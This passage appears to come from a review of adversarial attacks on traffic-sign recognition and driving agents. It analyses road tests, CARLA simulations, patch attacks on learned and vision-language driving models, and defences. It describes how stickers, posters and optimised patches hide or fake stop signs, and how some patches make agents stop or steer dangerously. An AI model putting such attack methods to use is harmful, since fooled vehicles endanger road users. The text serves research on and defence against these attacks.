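Ma, Wang and colleagues tested cars later that year in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or advertising but that detectors read as signs. The team, which shares two members with the four-car study, drove two production cars past the posters ten times in each scenario. The cars' displays showed a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign on 97% of the drives. Between drives, the researchers moved the car away from the site to clear its memory, so that a sign remembered from one drive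 would not count as a success on the next.

The result fits the prediction but doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The speed-limit poster fooled a research detector in 97.7% of frames on sunny days, so it might have worked just as well on a car without memory. Ma and colleagues also suggest that memory could raise their stop-sign poster's success at night from 47.8% of frames to 100% of approaches. They did not test this on a car, and one of their two cars could not recognise stop signs.

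A detector also has to recognise a false sign early for the car to stop. Ma and colleagues tested stop-sign posters in PASS, this time with the CARLA simulator. Their poster stopped the car in all ten runs, while older attacks that make a false sign appear, including SIB's, never did. They attribute the difference to recognition distance. In outdoor footage, the detector YOLO v3 recognised their poster from as far as 30 m but SIB's only from about 15 m. Brief recognition at close range may be enough to light a dashboard icon, but it leaves little time to brake.

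### Memory doesn't explain why only one car missed the signs

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memory is a major reason for the low success rate on commercial cars. This explains well how a texture can fool a detector in many frames and still fail over a whole approach. But if memory determined which cars were vulnerable, car 1, which forgot signs, should have been the easiest to fool. It recognised all six altered stop signs on every drive, while car 2, which remembered signs for at least a minute, missed two of them.

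Memory alone doesn't explain the speed-limit results for car 2 either. The car remembered both types of sign, but the attacks hid only the stop sign. Other differences must matter, perhaps in the detector, its training images, the confidence threshold or the camera. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have adjusted accuracy separately for each type of sign.

One weakness in the comparison with car 1 is that the shortest wait in the memory test was 20 seconds, so car 1 could have remembered a sign for up to that long. At 5 mph, a car covers 45 m in 20 seconds, which is nearly the whole approach. Car 1 may therefore have had enough memory to protect it in these tests, even if it stores signs by time instead of position. Separating the effects would require testing the same detector with its memory on and off, which would be much easier for a manufacturer than for an outside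 team.

The result for car 2 is also more striking than the 6.7% average suggests. At 5 mph, a memory time of a second or less gives the car at least 13 opportunities to recognise the sign over the last 30 m. If a texture had an independent 90% chance of defeating each one, it would hide the sign for a whole approach about a quarter of the time, and for three approaches in a row less than 2% of the time. The two successful textures must have hidden the sign from the car almost completely. Stickers alone probably don't explain this, because the same car recognised the other four stickered stop signs every time.

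The low speed probably made the attacks harder. An approach from 50 m takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but 3.2 seconds at 35 mph, so the cars had about seven times as long to get one good view of the sign as they would at 35 mph. Some of the 28 failed attacks might succeed at normal speed. In PASS, by contrast, low speed had helped the attacker.

### What the dashboard leaves out

Both car studies judged success by what appeared on a screen. If the stop-sign icon never appears, the recognition software has very likely missed the sign or rejected the detection. The car may still stop because of other information, such as a map entry, and if the car only displays signs, the driver does all the braking anyway.

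The icon's presence is equally incomplete evidence, because it shows only that the car recognised the sign at some point before passing it. For a stop sign, the distance at which the icon first appears would be a useful measurement, but the study's published results give only success or failure. For speed limits, the display can't show how far away the car recognised the sign, because these cars show the new limit only once they pass the sign.

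A car braking at 6 m/s² from 5 mph stops in less than half a metre, so it could recognise a stop sign extremely late without committing a violation. The 10 failed stop-sign combinations may therefore include textures that delayed recognition by many metres, which would matter at 35 mph. A low-speed test that recorded the distance at which the car recognised ordinary and altered signs would show whether they did.

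None of the altered speed-limit signs worked, and the experiment did not measure how any car drove in response to a sign. UC Irvine went beyond these results when it announced that stickers on stop or speed-limit signs can confuse self-driving vehicles and cause "unpredictable and possibly hazardous operations".

### Responses and later road tests

As of late 2026, the manufacturers seem to have made no public reply. Their only recorded reaction is the anonymity agreement they reached with Wang and colleagues when the team privately reported its findings. The agreement makes the experiment hard to repeat, because other researchers don't know which car missed the signs and can't tell whether its manufacturer has since changed the software. No independent team appears to have repeated the four-car test.

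A later road test, reported in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), used a research vehicle instead of a commercial car. Researchers printed a ShapeShifter stop sign optimised against the vehicle's own detector and approached it from 50 m away. The detector missed the sign at 25 m and 20 m, about where a car travelling at 35 mph has to start braking hard. For a car with spatial memory, those misses would matter only if the detector had also missed the sign earlier in the approach.

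The vehicle also ran a second model, which marks the pixels belonging to each object, and this model still found the sign at both distances. The researchers used the disagreement between the two models as a warning of an attack. A car with this check could respond to the altered sign before the detector recognised it, although an attacker who knew about both models could try to design a texture that fools both.

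## 2025: the CARLA experiment that measured a late stop

The tests on commercial cars did not measure how late a car recognises an altered sign, because the dashboard shows only whether the car recognised it. A simulator can measure this because it records the car's position at every moment. In February 2025, Romano Martinez and colleagues used CARLA to compare where a car travelling at 85 km/h stopped after detecting an ordinary stop sign and an altered one. It stopped 4.3 m before the ordinary sign and 10.3 m past the altered one. The pattern on the sign may account for only part of this 14.6 m difference.

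### What CARLA draws and what it controls

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator built on Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. One program, the server, simulates the town, its weather and its vehicles. The researcher's program, the client, reads the virtual sensors, runs the detector and sends back throttle, steering and brake values.

The camera's settings affect how far away a detector can find a sign. CARLA's *Sensors reference* gives a default image size of 800 × 600 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 90 degrees, which corresponds to a focal length of 400 pixels. At these settings, a 30-inch sign 38 m away is 8 pixels high. Optional effects such as grain, lens flare and automatic exposure make the image look more like a photograph.

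A stop sign in CARLA consists of a visible solid shape, with an image called a texture on its surface, and an invisible box that marks where the sign applies. CARLA's *Actors and blueprints* explains that the sign affects any vehicle inside the box. According to CARLA's *Traffic Manager*, the built-in autopilot gets the positions of vehicles and the influence of stop signs directly from the simulator's data, so it never uses the camera to find the sign. A new texture therefore cannot change how the autopilot responds to the sign, and a correct stop by the autopilot is no evidence that a camera would have recognised it.

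Researchers can change the texture in Unreal Engine's editor or, since late 2021, while the simulation is running. CARLA's *release 0.9.13* (2021) introduced texture changes during a simulation and lists adversarial attacks among their uses. In CARLA's *Change textures through the API*, the user exports the object's texture as an image file, edits it, and runs a short program that copies the new pixels onto the object. The 2021 release also reworked the vehicles' braking to match published performance data, so stopping distances may differ between older and newer versions.

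### Changing the sign or changing the camera image

Once the new pattern is on the sign, CARLA redraws it for every frame. It looks smaller from far away, slanted from the side and darker in shade, but its design stays the same throughout the approach, as a printed sticker's would.

An attacker who can intercept the camera's images has much more freedom than one who alters a physical sign. The attacker can change any pixel, including those showing the road or sky, and use a new pattern for every frame. The added noise doesn't have to be printed or keep working as the distance and light change. In *A Compositional Simulation Framework for Testing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Nader, Hatab and colleagues used CARLA to simulate this kind of attack. They assumed that an attacker had hijacked the camera feed, and used the fast gradient sign method to add noise to the images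 before they reached a speed-limit detector.

*Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA* (Huang, Ellis and Belguith, 2025) reports that two attacks on the image raised collision rates from 12% to over 60% in town and from 3% to over 95% on a motorway. However, even the fastest attack would have to run at least 60 times faster to keep up with a car that must respond within 50 milliseconds, which implies about three seconds of computing per frame. A texture on a sign needs no computing during the drive, but it can't adapt to each frame, so these collision rates are a poor guide to what a printed sign could do.

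### Detector scores in sun and rain

Two earlier projects put textures on CARLA's stop signs but measured only the detector's response. In February 2024, Lan, Choong and colleagues presented a toolkit called CARLA-A3 in *Demo*. It has separate modules that set up the scene and weather, generate a texture, render it on the sign, run a detector and calculate the scores. The team used it to compare textures from four attack methods in the same scene, then to compare ordinary and altered signs in different weather. Testing in the same simulated scene removes many of the filming differences that made the older success rates so hard to compare.

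In a University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defenses for Automated and Connected Vehicles*, Zhang (2024) measured the effect of light and weather on an adversarial patch. Zhang optimised the patch against YOLOv5 by averaging over random views, with a total variation penalty, and put it on a stop sign in CARLA. Zhang then averaged the detector's confidence over ten frames, counting a missed sign as zero, and tested a patch of random noise as a control.

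| Sunlight at the location | Weather | No patch | Random noise | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the face of the sign | Sunny | 0.657 | 0.441 | 0.203 |
| On the face of the sign | Rain | 0.791 | 0.564 | 0.489 |
| From the side | Sunny | 0.696 | 0.610 | 0.585 |
| From the side | Rain | 0.699 | 0.666 | 0.542 |
| From behind the sign | Sunny | 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.572 |
| From behind the sign | Rain | 0.615 | 0.598 | 0.557 |

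With the sun on the sign, the optimised patch reduced confidence by 69%, and a patch of random noise reduced it by a third. At the same place in the rain, the optimised patch reduced it by 38% and the noise by 29%, so the optimised pattern added little to the effect of covering part of the sign. With the sun behind the sign, neither patch made much difference. Zhang attributes this to brightness, since a patch in shadow is harder for the detector to pick up. A texture that works well at one junction might therefore have almost no effect at another.

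These averages are not enough to predict whether a car would brake. An average of 0.203 could come from ten detections at about 0.2, or from three detections at about 0.68 and seven misses. If the threshold is 0.5 and one detection is enough to trigger the brakes, the car would brake only in the second case.

### Five textures edited by hand

Romano Martinez and colleagues connected the detector to the brakes. They exported the texture of CARLA's stop sign, edited it in the free image editor GIMP, and made a separate build of the simulator for each altered sign. Their five designs were based on ShapeShifter, RP2, two textures from the Lu group's December 2017 paper, and Yang and colleagues' 2020 attack on road-sign recognition.

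The published patterns came from long searches against particular models. The new versions were manual edits "inspired by" those papers, and the team did not optimise them against the detector in its simulated car, so they are a weak test of what a capable attacker could achieve. All five still lowered the detection score, which was 75% for the ordinary sign. One of the two Lu designs lowered it most, and the team chose the Lu attack for its braking tests.

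The paper criticises earlier sticker attacks because human drivers can often notice them, and it calls for research on attacks that need no physical access. But its own textures imitate the same conspicuous designs, and outside a simulator someone would have to attach them to the sign.

### Where the car stopped

The tests took place in Town07, one of CARLA's ready-made maps. In each test, the car started far enough from the sign to reach 85 km/h (53 mph, or 23.6 m/s) before the sign came within the detector's range. It held that speed until a detection triggered the team's constant automatic braking.

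Romano Martinez and colleagues report the stopping positions as map coordinates. The sign stands at −50.5 m along the direction of travel, and the coordinate decreases as the car moves forward.

| Test | Stopping position | Relative to the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | −46.2 m | 4.3 m before |
| Altered sign | −60.8 m | 10.3 m past |
| Altered sign, adjusted braking | −43.5 m | 7.0 m before |
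| Altered sign, side camera | −47.5 m | 3.0 m before |
| CARLA autopilot | −44.5 m | 6.0 m before |

The autopilot, which doesn't use the camera, serves only as a reference point.

The car did eventually detect the altered sign, or it would not have braked at all, so the texture only delayed recognition.

### How late the braking was

The paper gives no detection times, but a hand calculation from the stopping positions yields the delay. If the car braked equally hard in both runs, it needed the same distance to stop, so it must have started braking 14.6 m later for the altered sign. At 23.6 m/s, that takes

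14.6 / 23.6 = 0.62 seconds

or about 12 frames for a camera that takes 20 a second.

Even with the ordinary sign, the car's margin was only 4.3 m, or 0.18 seconds at that speed, so a delay of four frames would have carried it past the sign. The earlier closed-loop tests used speeds of 10 to 35 mph, at which a car travels less far during the same delay.

The speed at which the car passed the altered sign also follows from the stopping formula, once a deceleration is assumed:

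speed at the sign = √(2 × deceleration × 10.3 m)

Two values for the car's deceleration seem reasonable. Wang and colleagues used a maximum of 6 m/s² in their 2023 simulations. In the Tennessee team's later tests, the car typically took 2.7 seconds to stop, which gives 8.7 m/s² if it again started from 85 km/h. The table shows what each value implies.

| Assumed deceleration | Braking distance | Braking began, ordinary sign | Braking began, altered sign | Speed at the altered sign |
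|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 46 m | 51 m before | 36 m before | 40 km/h |
| 8.7 m/s² | 32 m | 36 m before | 22 m before | 48 km/h |

These are estimates, not measurements from the experiment. In either case, the car would have entered the junction at a normal speed for town traffic.

### Whether the pattern caused the delay

The experiment had no control with a plain sticker. In Zhang's sunny test, random noise accounted for almost half of the drop in confidence, so covering part of the sign can have a large effect by itself. A grey rectangle or ordinary graffiti might also have made the car in Town07 stop late. That would still be a safety problem, but it would be evidence of a detector that performs poorly on damaged signs rather than of a successful adversarial design.

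Romano Martinez and colleagues also don't state how many times they ran each test, and they give only one stopping position for each. A difference of one or two frames could not explain the result, since the car travels only 1.2 m per frame at 20 frames a second. But a score that hovers around the threshold could cross it much earlier in one run than in another. Without repeated runs, readers can't tell how much of the 14.6 m is ordinary variation.

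The braking rule is simpler than those in the 2022 and 2023 simulations. The paper does not describe tracking, so a single detection above the threshold was apparently enough to start braking. This helps the car stop in time, but the constant braking makes that harder. The delay also depends on the detector and the threshold, and the paper specifies neither.

### Adjusted braking

The team's first defence replaces constant braking with braking that depends on speed and distance. Once the detector has found the sign, the program estimates the distance d from the height of the detected box, using the pinhole relation in reverse. It then calculates the deceleration a that would stop the car, travelling at speed v, within that distance:

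a = v² / (2d)

Finally, it converts this into a brake command b between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking):

b = the smaller of (a / 9.81) × M and 1

The team assumes a typical car can decelerate at up to 9.81 m/s² in ideal conditions. M is a multiplier, usually between 0.6 and 1, that makes the braking gentler.

At 85 km/h and 38 m from the sign, the car needs to decelerate at 7.3 m/s². With M at 1, the brake command is 0.75. At 25 m, the car would need 11.2 m/s², which is more than the assumed maximum, so the program brakes fully and the car still overruns the sign. If the brakes respond in proportion to the command and the program recalculates it continuously, a car that starts braking at 38 m with M at 0.6 brakes too gently at first and stops about 3 m past the sign. The paper does not report the value of M used in the tests.

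With adjusted braking, the car stopped 7.0 m before the altered sign, farther back than it had for the ordinary sign without the defence. The defence can only make the car brake harder after the sign is detected. It can't make the detector find the sign sooner, because the distance estimate requires a detected box.

Even at a deceleration of 9.81 m/s², a car needs 28.4 m to stop from 85 km/h, so the car that stopped 7.0 m before the sign must have started braking at least 35.4 m away from it. If the undefended car detected the altered sign at the same point, it took at least 45.7 m to stop and decelerated at no more than about 6.1 m/s². In that case, 40 km/h is a more plausible estimate of its speed at the sign than 48 km/h.

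On this reading, the undefended car overran the sign while using less than two-thirds of the braking it was assumed to have. Full braking after the same late detection would have stopped it in time, as hard braking did in Wang and colleagues' test of the original FTE attack. Alternatively, the detector may have happened to detect the altered sign earlier in the defended run, in which case the variation between runs is large and the undefended result is less reliable.

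### A second camera looking at the same sign

The other defence adds a side camera, and the car brakes fully as soon as that camera detects the stop sign. Romano Martinez and colleagues call this sensor fusion and present it as a backup for a compromised front camera. With it, the car stopped 3.0 m before the altered sign.

In this attack, however, the front camera works normally, and both cameras see the altered sign. To stop where it did, the car must have started full braking at least 31.4 m away, again assuming a limit of 9.81 m/s². The sign stood 3.9 m to the side of the car's path, so at that distance it was about 7 degrees from straight ahead. The side camera must have seen the printed face from nearly the same angle as the front camera. A texture optimised over many viewing angles, like those of ShapeShifter, would probably affect both.

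Full braking may explain this result too. A useful control would have been to brake fully on the front camera's detection alone. If the car had still stopped before the sign, the side camera would have added nothing.

A different kind of sensor offers a more independent check. *RACF* compares a depth camera's distance measurement with one from lidar, which uses laser pulses, and corrects the camera's measurement when the two disagree. A printed pattern is unlikely to change the sign's position in the lidar data. But lidar alone does not identify the object as a stop sign, and *RACF* still relies on a camera model to locate the sign.

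### The same defences in other towns

The team then tested both defences together on three maps, with the sign at its standard position, farther from the road or nearer to it. They recorded the distance at which braking began and the time the car took to stop. The last column below shows the distance covered during that time, calculated by hand assuming steady braking from 85 km/h.

| Map and sign position | Braking began, ordinary sign | Braking began, altered sign | Time to stop, altered sign | Distance needed |
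|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town07, standard | 39.1 m | 38.0 m | 2.70 s | 31.9 m |
| Town03, far | 36.0 m | 25.6 m | 2.55 s | 30.1 m |
| Town03, near | 33.3 m | 35.0 m | 2.75 s | 32.5 m |
| Town10, far | 39.1 m | 35.0 m | 2.70 s | 31.9 m |
| Town10, near | 39.1 m | 35.0 m | 2.70 s | 31.9 m |

In four of the five cases, the car had enough room to stop before the altered sign. The exception is the "far" position in Town03, where braking began 25.6 m away. Even braking at 9.81 m/s², the car needs 28.4 m to stop, so it should have overrun the sign by about 3 m. The reported stopping time suggests an overrun of 4 to 5 m. Romano Martinez and colleagues give no final positions for these tests. They conclude that the defences worked consistently across the different maps and sign positions, but their figures for this case are evidence against this.

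The result could still hold if the speed or the distance is wrong. At 72 km/h instead of 85, the car would have stopped level with the sign. The distances appear to be the car's own estimates, since each one in the paper equals about 1,330 divided by a whole number from 34 to 52, as the pinhole relation would give for boxes measured in whole pixels. A box drawn too tall would make the sign seem closer than it was.

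Another possibility is that the team miscalculated the focal length. Their formula combines the field of view with the image height, but CARLA's field-of-view setting is the horizontal angle. At the default image size, this mistake would make every distance a quarter too short. The Town03 car would then have started braking 34 m away, with room to stop. But the Town07 car would have started braking 51 m away and stopped about 19 m short of the sign, which fits poorly with the 3 m and 7 m measured for the separate defences.

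At the near position in Town03, the car started braking 1.7 m earlier for the altered sign than for the ordinary one. The texture presumably didn't help the detector, so differences of a metre or two between runs probably mean little.

The braking delay caused by the altered sign in Town07 also fell, from 14.6 m in the original test to 1.1 m in this one. One possible reason is that the program now waited to brake until the sign was close enough. Three of the five ordinary signs triggered braking at exactly 39.1 m, the first whole-pixel estimate below 40 m. Such a distance limit would hide most of the difference in detection range, although the paper doesn't mention one.

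The stopping times suggest that the adjusted braking formula played only a small part when both defences were active. In Town07, the car stopped in 2.7 seconds, but it would have taken 3.2 seconds if it had braked evenly over the available 38 m. The side camera's command to brake fully probably took over.

### What a slower defence costs

Neither defence makes the detector itself harder to fool. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to do this by generating several slightly different detectors for each frame and combining their results, so that an attacker cannot tune a texture to one fixed model. Their tests include full drives up to a patched stop sign in OpenCDA, a driving framework that works with CARLA.

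Running several detectors may take too long for a car approaching at 85 km/h. On a small onboard computer, a single YOLO model processed 66.9 frames a second, but an ensemble of ten processed only 5.4. At the slower rate, the car travels 4.4 m between frames. A tracker that requires four detections in a row would need at least 0.56 seconds to confirm the sign, almost as long as the delay in the Town07 experiment. The defence could then reduce the distance left for braking by nearly as much as the attack.

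Wu and colleagues therefore also designed an on-demand version, which normally runs one detector and activates the others when a tracked object suddenly disappears. They report that it was fast enough to stop the car safely at a patched sign. The trigger is suited to textures that make the detector lose a sign it has already found. It would be less useful against the kind of delay in the Town07 test, where the car seems to have braked on its first detection, because the tracker cannot lose a sign it has never registered.

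## Late 2025 to 2026: tests on learned driving agents and small-scale cars

In late 2025, researchers began testing adversarial patterns on learned driving agents, which use neural networks to turn camera images into driving decisions, and on robot cars small enough to drive indoors. The patterns aimed at learned agents mostly made them stop for no reason, whereas a hiding attack on a stop sign is meant to keep a car from stopping. The evidence on missed stop signs comes mainly from the robot cars.

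### Patches that stopped complete driving agents

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition that scores driving agents on set routes in the simulator. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three open-source entries (TCP, NEAT and Rails) without changing their code. They put the adversarial pattern on the road surface instead of on a sign.

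TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next, and a controller converts these into steering and throttle. To make the car stop, the team searched for a patch that minimised

Σ (xᵢ² + yᵢ²)

where (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the position of waypoint i relative to the car. When the sum is close to zero, all the waypoints lie where the car already is, so the controller brings it to a halt. Rails outputs brake commands directly, so for that agent the search maximised braking.

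The patches stopped all three agents. For TCP, the team also ran the route with no patch, with random noise, and with a patch optimised without accounting for the simulator's lighting. The car drove on in all three cases, and three repeats gave the same results. CARLA's daylight bleaches colours, so a pattern optimised from the original image file looks different on the road. Wong and colleagues concluded that a patch has to account for the simulator's lighting, colour and resolution. An attack that fails in CARLA may therefore have failed only because its colours were wrong.

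The team could not fully model the lighting, so it switched off lighting effects on the patch, which then kept the same colours in sun and shade. A printed sheet's colours would look different in each, so the result is weak evidence about printed patches outdoors.

Patches designed to steer the car failed at first. They shifted the path TCP's network predicted, but the car stayed in its lane. TCP and NEAT both compare the predicted direction with the direction to the next GPS point on the route, and follow the GPS direction if the two differ too much. With this rule disabled, the patch steered TCP out of its lane. NEAT still followed its route, probably because of its controller. The team calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the test town.

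Here a perception error did not change how the car drove, but the same rule would not help a car that misses a stop sign. The route continues past the sign, so the GPS direction would not make the car brake. A map that includes stop signs could help, as it did in the PASS simulations.

### Most learned agents run ordinary stop signs

A hiding attack can only be tested on an agent that stops for an unaltered sign. *Dynamic Deception* tested all the agents in a toolkit that supports 27, and only SimLingo responded to stop signs as expected. The paper suggests that the competition's scoring may be partly responsible. Running a stop sign multiplies an agent's score by 0.8, a milder penalty than for many other offences, so agents may learn to treat stop signs as unimportant.

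*TrafficSignBench* (2026) found a similar weakness without any attacks, in a closed-loop test of 34 kinds of traffic sign. Standard planners succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0% of cases. Success seems to require both obeying the sign and reaching the destination, so not every failure is a violation. After extra training, one planner's success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%, and the planner violated a sign in 3.4% of runs.

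An attack's effect is also harder to measure when the agent drives poorly without it. If an agent runs half of all ordinary stop signs, a violation at an altered one is weak evidence that the texture caused it. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacked driving models that reason in words, found that when the car was already making a mistake, an attack could push it away from that mistake and so appear to make it safer.

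### How long a false stop sign has to last

*Dynamic Deception* argues that most attacks fail to change how a car drives because they are visible only briefly or from a small area. To test this, the team altered a picture of a red camellia so that YOLOv5 would detect it as a stop sign, then tried it on SimLingo, a driving agent that uses a language model to interpret the camera view. On an ordinary sign pole, the picture made the car stop much as a real sign did.

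The team then removed the stop sign from a junction in Town07 and put the picture on pedestrians' T-shirts. With one pedestrian, the car never made a false stop. With two, each wearing half of the picture, the result depended on whether they stood still or walked along the pavement at the car's speed. The table gives the number of false stops in ten runs and the average number of times per run that SimLingo reported a stop sign.

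| Clothing of the two pedestrians | Standing: false stops | Standing: reports | Walking: false stops | Walking: reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 21.8 | 1 | 13.0 |
| Unaltered flower | 0 | 26.3 | 3 | 23.0 |
| Altered flower | 0 | 25.8 | 5 | 22.3 |

The standing pedestrians caused more stop-sign reports than the walking ones, yet the car never stopped for them. According to the team, the walking pedestrians kept the picture in view, so the car slowed down well before the junction and further reports then brought it to a halt. The number of misread frames therefore did not reliably predict the car's behaviour.

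The experiment is much weaker evidence that the adversarial pattern mattered. If the altered and unaltered flowers worked equally well, a gap at least as large as five stops against three would occur by chance about 65% of the time. The researchers warn that an ordinary red flower can fool the agent.

SimLingo also reported stop signs about six times per run when there were no pedestrians and no sign at the junction. It seems to associate junctions with stop signs, so it might slow down even if a texture hid a real one.

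Ma and colleagues' false-sign posters, which stopped a simulated car in all ten runs, worked from farther away, but their range varied with the detector. At 25 to 30 m, YOLO v3 classified the poster as a stop sign in 98% of frames, YOLO v11 in 62% and YOLO v4 in 17%. A car using YOLO v4 would probably have reacted later, if at all.

### Driving models that use language

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language driving models in CARLA. They put one patch on a bus shelter, to make the model accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and another on a motorway billboard, to make it turn towards a barrier. The black-box attack needed about 6,000 queries to a model for each patch.

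The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5 to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3% without the attack. The errors lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, sampled every half second. That is about three to four seconds, longer than the short memory of an Apollo-style tracker. These are still model-level success rates, because they measure recommendations rather than collisions.

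Other tests of learned agents were more relevant to stop signs but did not alter one. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) includes a closed-loop scenario with a stop sign, but it attacks the model through instructions such as "make a left turn without stopping". *AD$^2$* (2026) interferes with the camera signal and describes closed-loop testing as still rare in this field. No published study from 2026 seems to have put a texture on a real stop sign and measured how often a vision-language or end-to-end agent then drives past it. Such an agent might do so more or less often than a modular car, because it can use the road layout as a clue to where it should stop but may have no tracker to retain the sign when it is missed for a few frames.

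### Plain squares as a control

In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an adversarial pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign. They attached printed patches to a stop sign in front of a Quanser QCar, a small research car, and compared them with plain white and black squares of the same size.

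The patches looked like distorted pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. The team made them by adjusting the numbers fed into an image generator until the resulting picture lowered the detector's stop-sign score. This keeps the patch looking more like a natural picture than adjusting pixels directly would. The team designed the patches on a medium-sized version of YOLOv5 and tested them on a smaller version that ran on the car. The team had trained both versions on street signs pasted into photographs from the car's camera.

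The car and the sign stood still. For each combination of patch, size, position and distance, the team averaged the detector's confidence over 15 seconds. The table shows the results for the largest patches, averaged over the two plain squares and the three animal patterns.

| Distance | Confidence, ordinary sign | Change with plain squares | Change with adversarial patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
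| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The largest single drop in confidence was 0.36, at 0.30 m. At that distance, plain squares produced roughly 70% of the average effect of the large patterns. At 0.45 m and beyond, the adversarial design added nothing on average, and at 0.60 m the black square lowered confidence more than any of the three patterns.

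The design did matter for the smallest patches. At 0.30 m, small plain squares left confidence almost unchanged, while small adversarial patterns lowered it by 0.13 to 0.22. Optimising the pattern seems to help most when the attacker can cover only a small part of the sign and the camera is close enough to capture the detail.

Even the farthest position in this test, 0.90 m, corresponds to a short distance on a real road. The largest patch filled 14.2% of the image at 0.30 m, so it would have filled about 1.6% at 0.90 m. For the camera in the earlier worked example, a whole stop sign 20 m away fills little more than 0.1%. The experiment therefore covers the end of an approach, where a car at normal speed can no longer stop in time.

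An experiment without a plain-paper control cannot show that an adversarial pattern caused a missed or late detection. The Town07 late-stop experiment also lacked this control. If plain paper works nearly as well as the pattern, the attacker needs no knowledge of the model, and a defence that looks for unusual patterns may miss the attack.

Random patterns had little effect in two studies of learned agents. Wong and colleagues' random noise did not stop TCP. *Off the Rails* (2026), which tested end-to-end planners on recorded drives, found that a patch of random texture left collision rates unchanged, while an optimised patch succeeded against all four planners on one drive. Wong and colleagues' patch lay on the road, where it hid nothing the car needed to recognise. A patch on a stop sign always hides part of what the car needs to recognise, so a control for a stop-sign attack has to cover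 the same part of the sign as the attack patch.

### A small car that failed to stop

*RACF* connected detection to braking on a QCar 2, a newer model of the same research car. The car drove around an indoor map and braked once it had detected a stop sign enough times and estimated that the sign was within a set distance. A stop counted as successful only if the car braked in time, so the failures include late braking as well as missed signs.

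| Test | Successful stops | Braking latency in successful stops |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 of 30 | 0.16 ± 0.02 s |
| Attack | 5 of 30 | 2.65 ± 0.21 s |
| Attack with defence | 24 of 30 | 0.19 ± 0.03 s |

Latency is the time from the first valid signal to stop until the car reaches its braking threshold, 0.60 m from the sign. The averages leave out failed stops, so the 2.65 seconds comes from only five stops. The attacks lasted between 0.5 and 3 seconds, and the car should have coped best with the short ones, so an average latency close to the length of the longest attack is hard to explain.

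In a separate test without the defence, the attack's success depended on how long it lasted.

| Duration of attack | Frames in which the detector lost the sign | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7–8 | 50% |
| 1 s | 15–16 | 90% |
| 3 s | 48–58 | 100% |

Interpolating between these rates gives an expected success rate of about 90% for attacks with durations spread evenly from 0.5 to 3 seconds. The main test had 25 failures in 30 stops (83%), which is close to this estimate.

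The paper's trial counts are inconsistent. The text describes ten runs per setting with two stops in each, or 20 stops, but the results list 30. The reported stop rate of 17% under attack matches 5 out of 30 and is impossible with 20 stops, so the description of the runs is probably wrong. This doesn't change the main result, because the gap between 5 and 24 successful stops is too large.

A bigger limitation is that the patch had to cover at least 90% of the sign. At 30% or 60% coverage, the detector still found the sign occasionally, and the car stopped every time. A plain sheet of paper covering 90% of a stop sign would probably also hide it from both people and detectors. *RACF* shows that failing to detect the sign at the wrong moment can prevent a small car from stopping, but it is not good evidence that the pattern itself caused the failure.

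The timing also differed from that of a printed texture, which is there from the beginning. The patch appeared only after the car had reliably detected the sign, covered the sign during the critical part of the approach, and then disappeared. A car with spatial memory would have stored the sign before the attack began, so it could have stopped even after losing sight of it.

### Correcting the distance with a second sensor

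The defence in *RACF* calculates a weight w from the disagreement r between the depth camera's distance and the lidar's:

w = ((r − low threshold) / (high threshold − low threshold))^γ

The fraction is limited to values between 0 and 1, and γ sets how quickly the weight rises. The car then uses

distance = (1 − w) × camera distance + w × repaired distance

Suppose the thresholds are 0.1 m and 0.5 m, γ is 1, the camera reads 2.0 m and lidar reads 1.7 m. The readings differ by 0.3 m, so w is 0.5. If the repaired distance is 1.7 m, the car uses 1.85 m. When the readings differ by 0.1 m or less, the car uses the camera's reading unchanged.

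The repaired distance is the camera's reading plus a correction from a small network, which relies partly on a forecast from recent readings and on that forecast's uncertainty. Attempts to convert lidar readings into camera distances gave unstable results, so the team did not simply switch to lidar. The team attributes the instability to the sensors' different geometry and to errors in locating the object. In recorded data with strong interference, the typical error was 0.60 m for lidar alone, 0.50 m for the forecast alone and 0.32 m for the full method.

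The defence fills short gaps in the camera's detections by forecasting the distance to the stop sign from earlier distances. Most of the six remaining failures came from attacks lasting three seconds, longer than the method could fill. It would probably not help against a texture that hides the sign from the start, because the car would have no earlier distances to forecast from.

### Training recognition to resist altered signs

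Another approach makes the recognition model itself harder to fool. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, presented a training method called LAMDA. A vision-language model first describes each type of sign in words, such as "octagonal red sign; mandatory stop", and a text encoder turns the descriptions and the sign names into lists of numbers. A traffic-sign classifier then trains on ordinary pictures with the loss

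L = L(label) + λ × L(description) + μ × L(name)

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises internal features that don't match the description of the correct sign, and the third makes the classifier's scores reflect which sign names are similar in meaning. The weights λ and μ worked best at 1. After training, the team discards the text components, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

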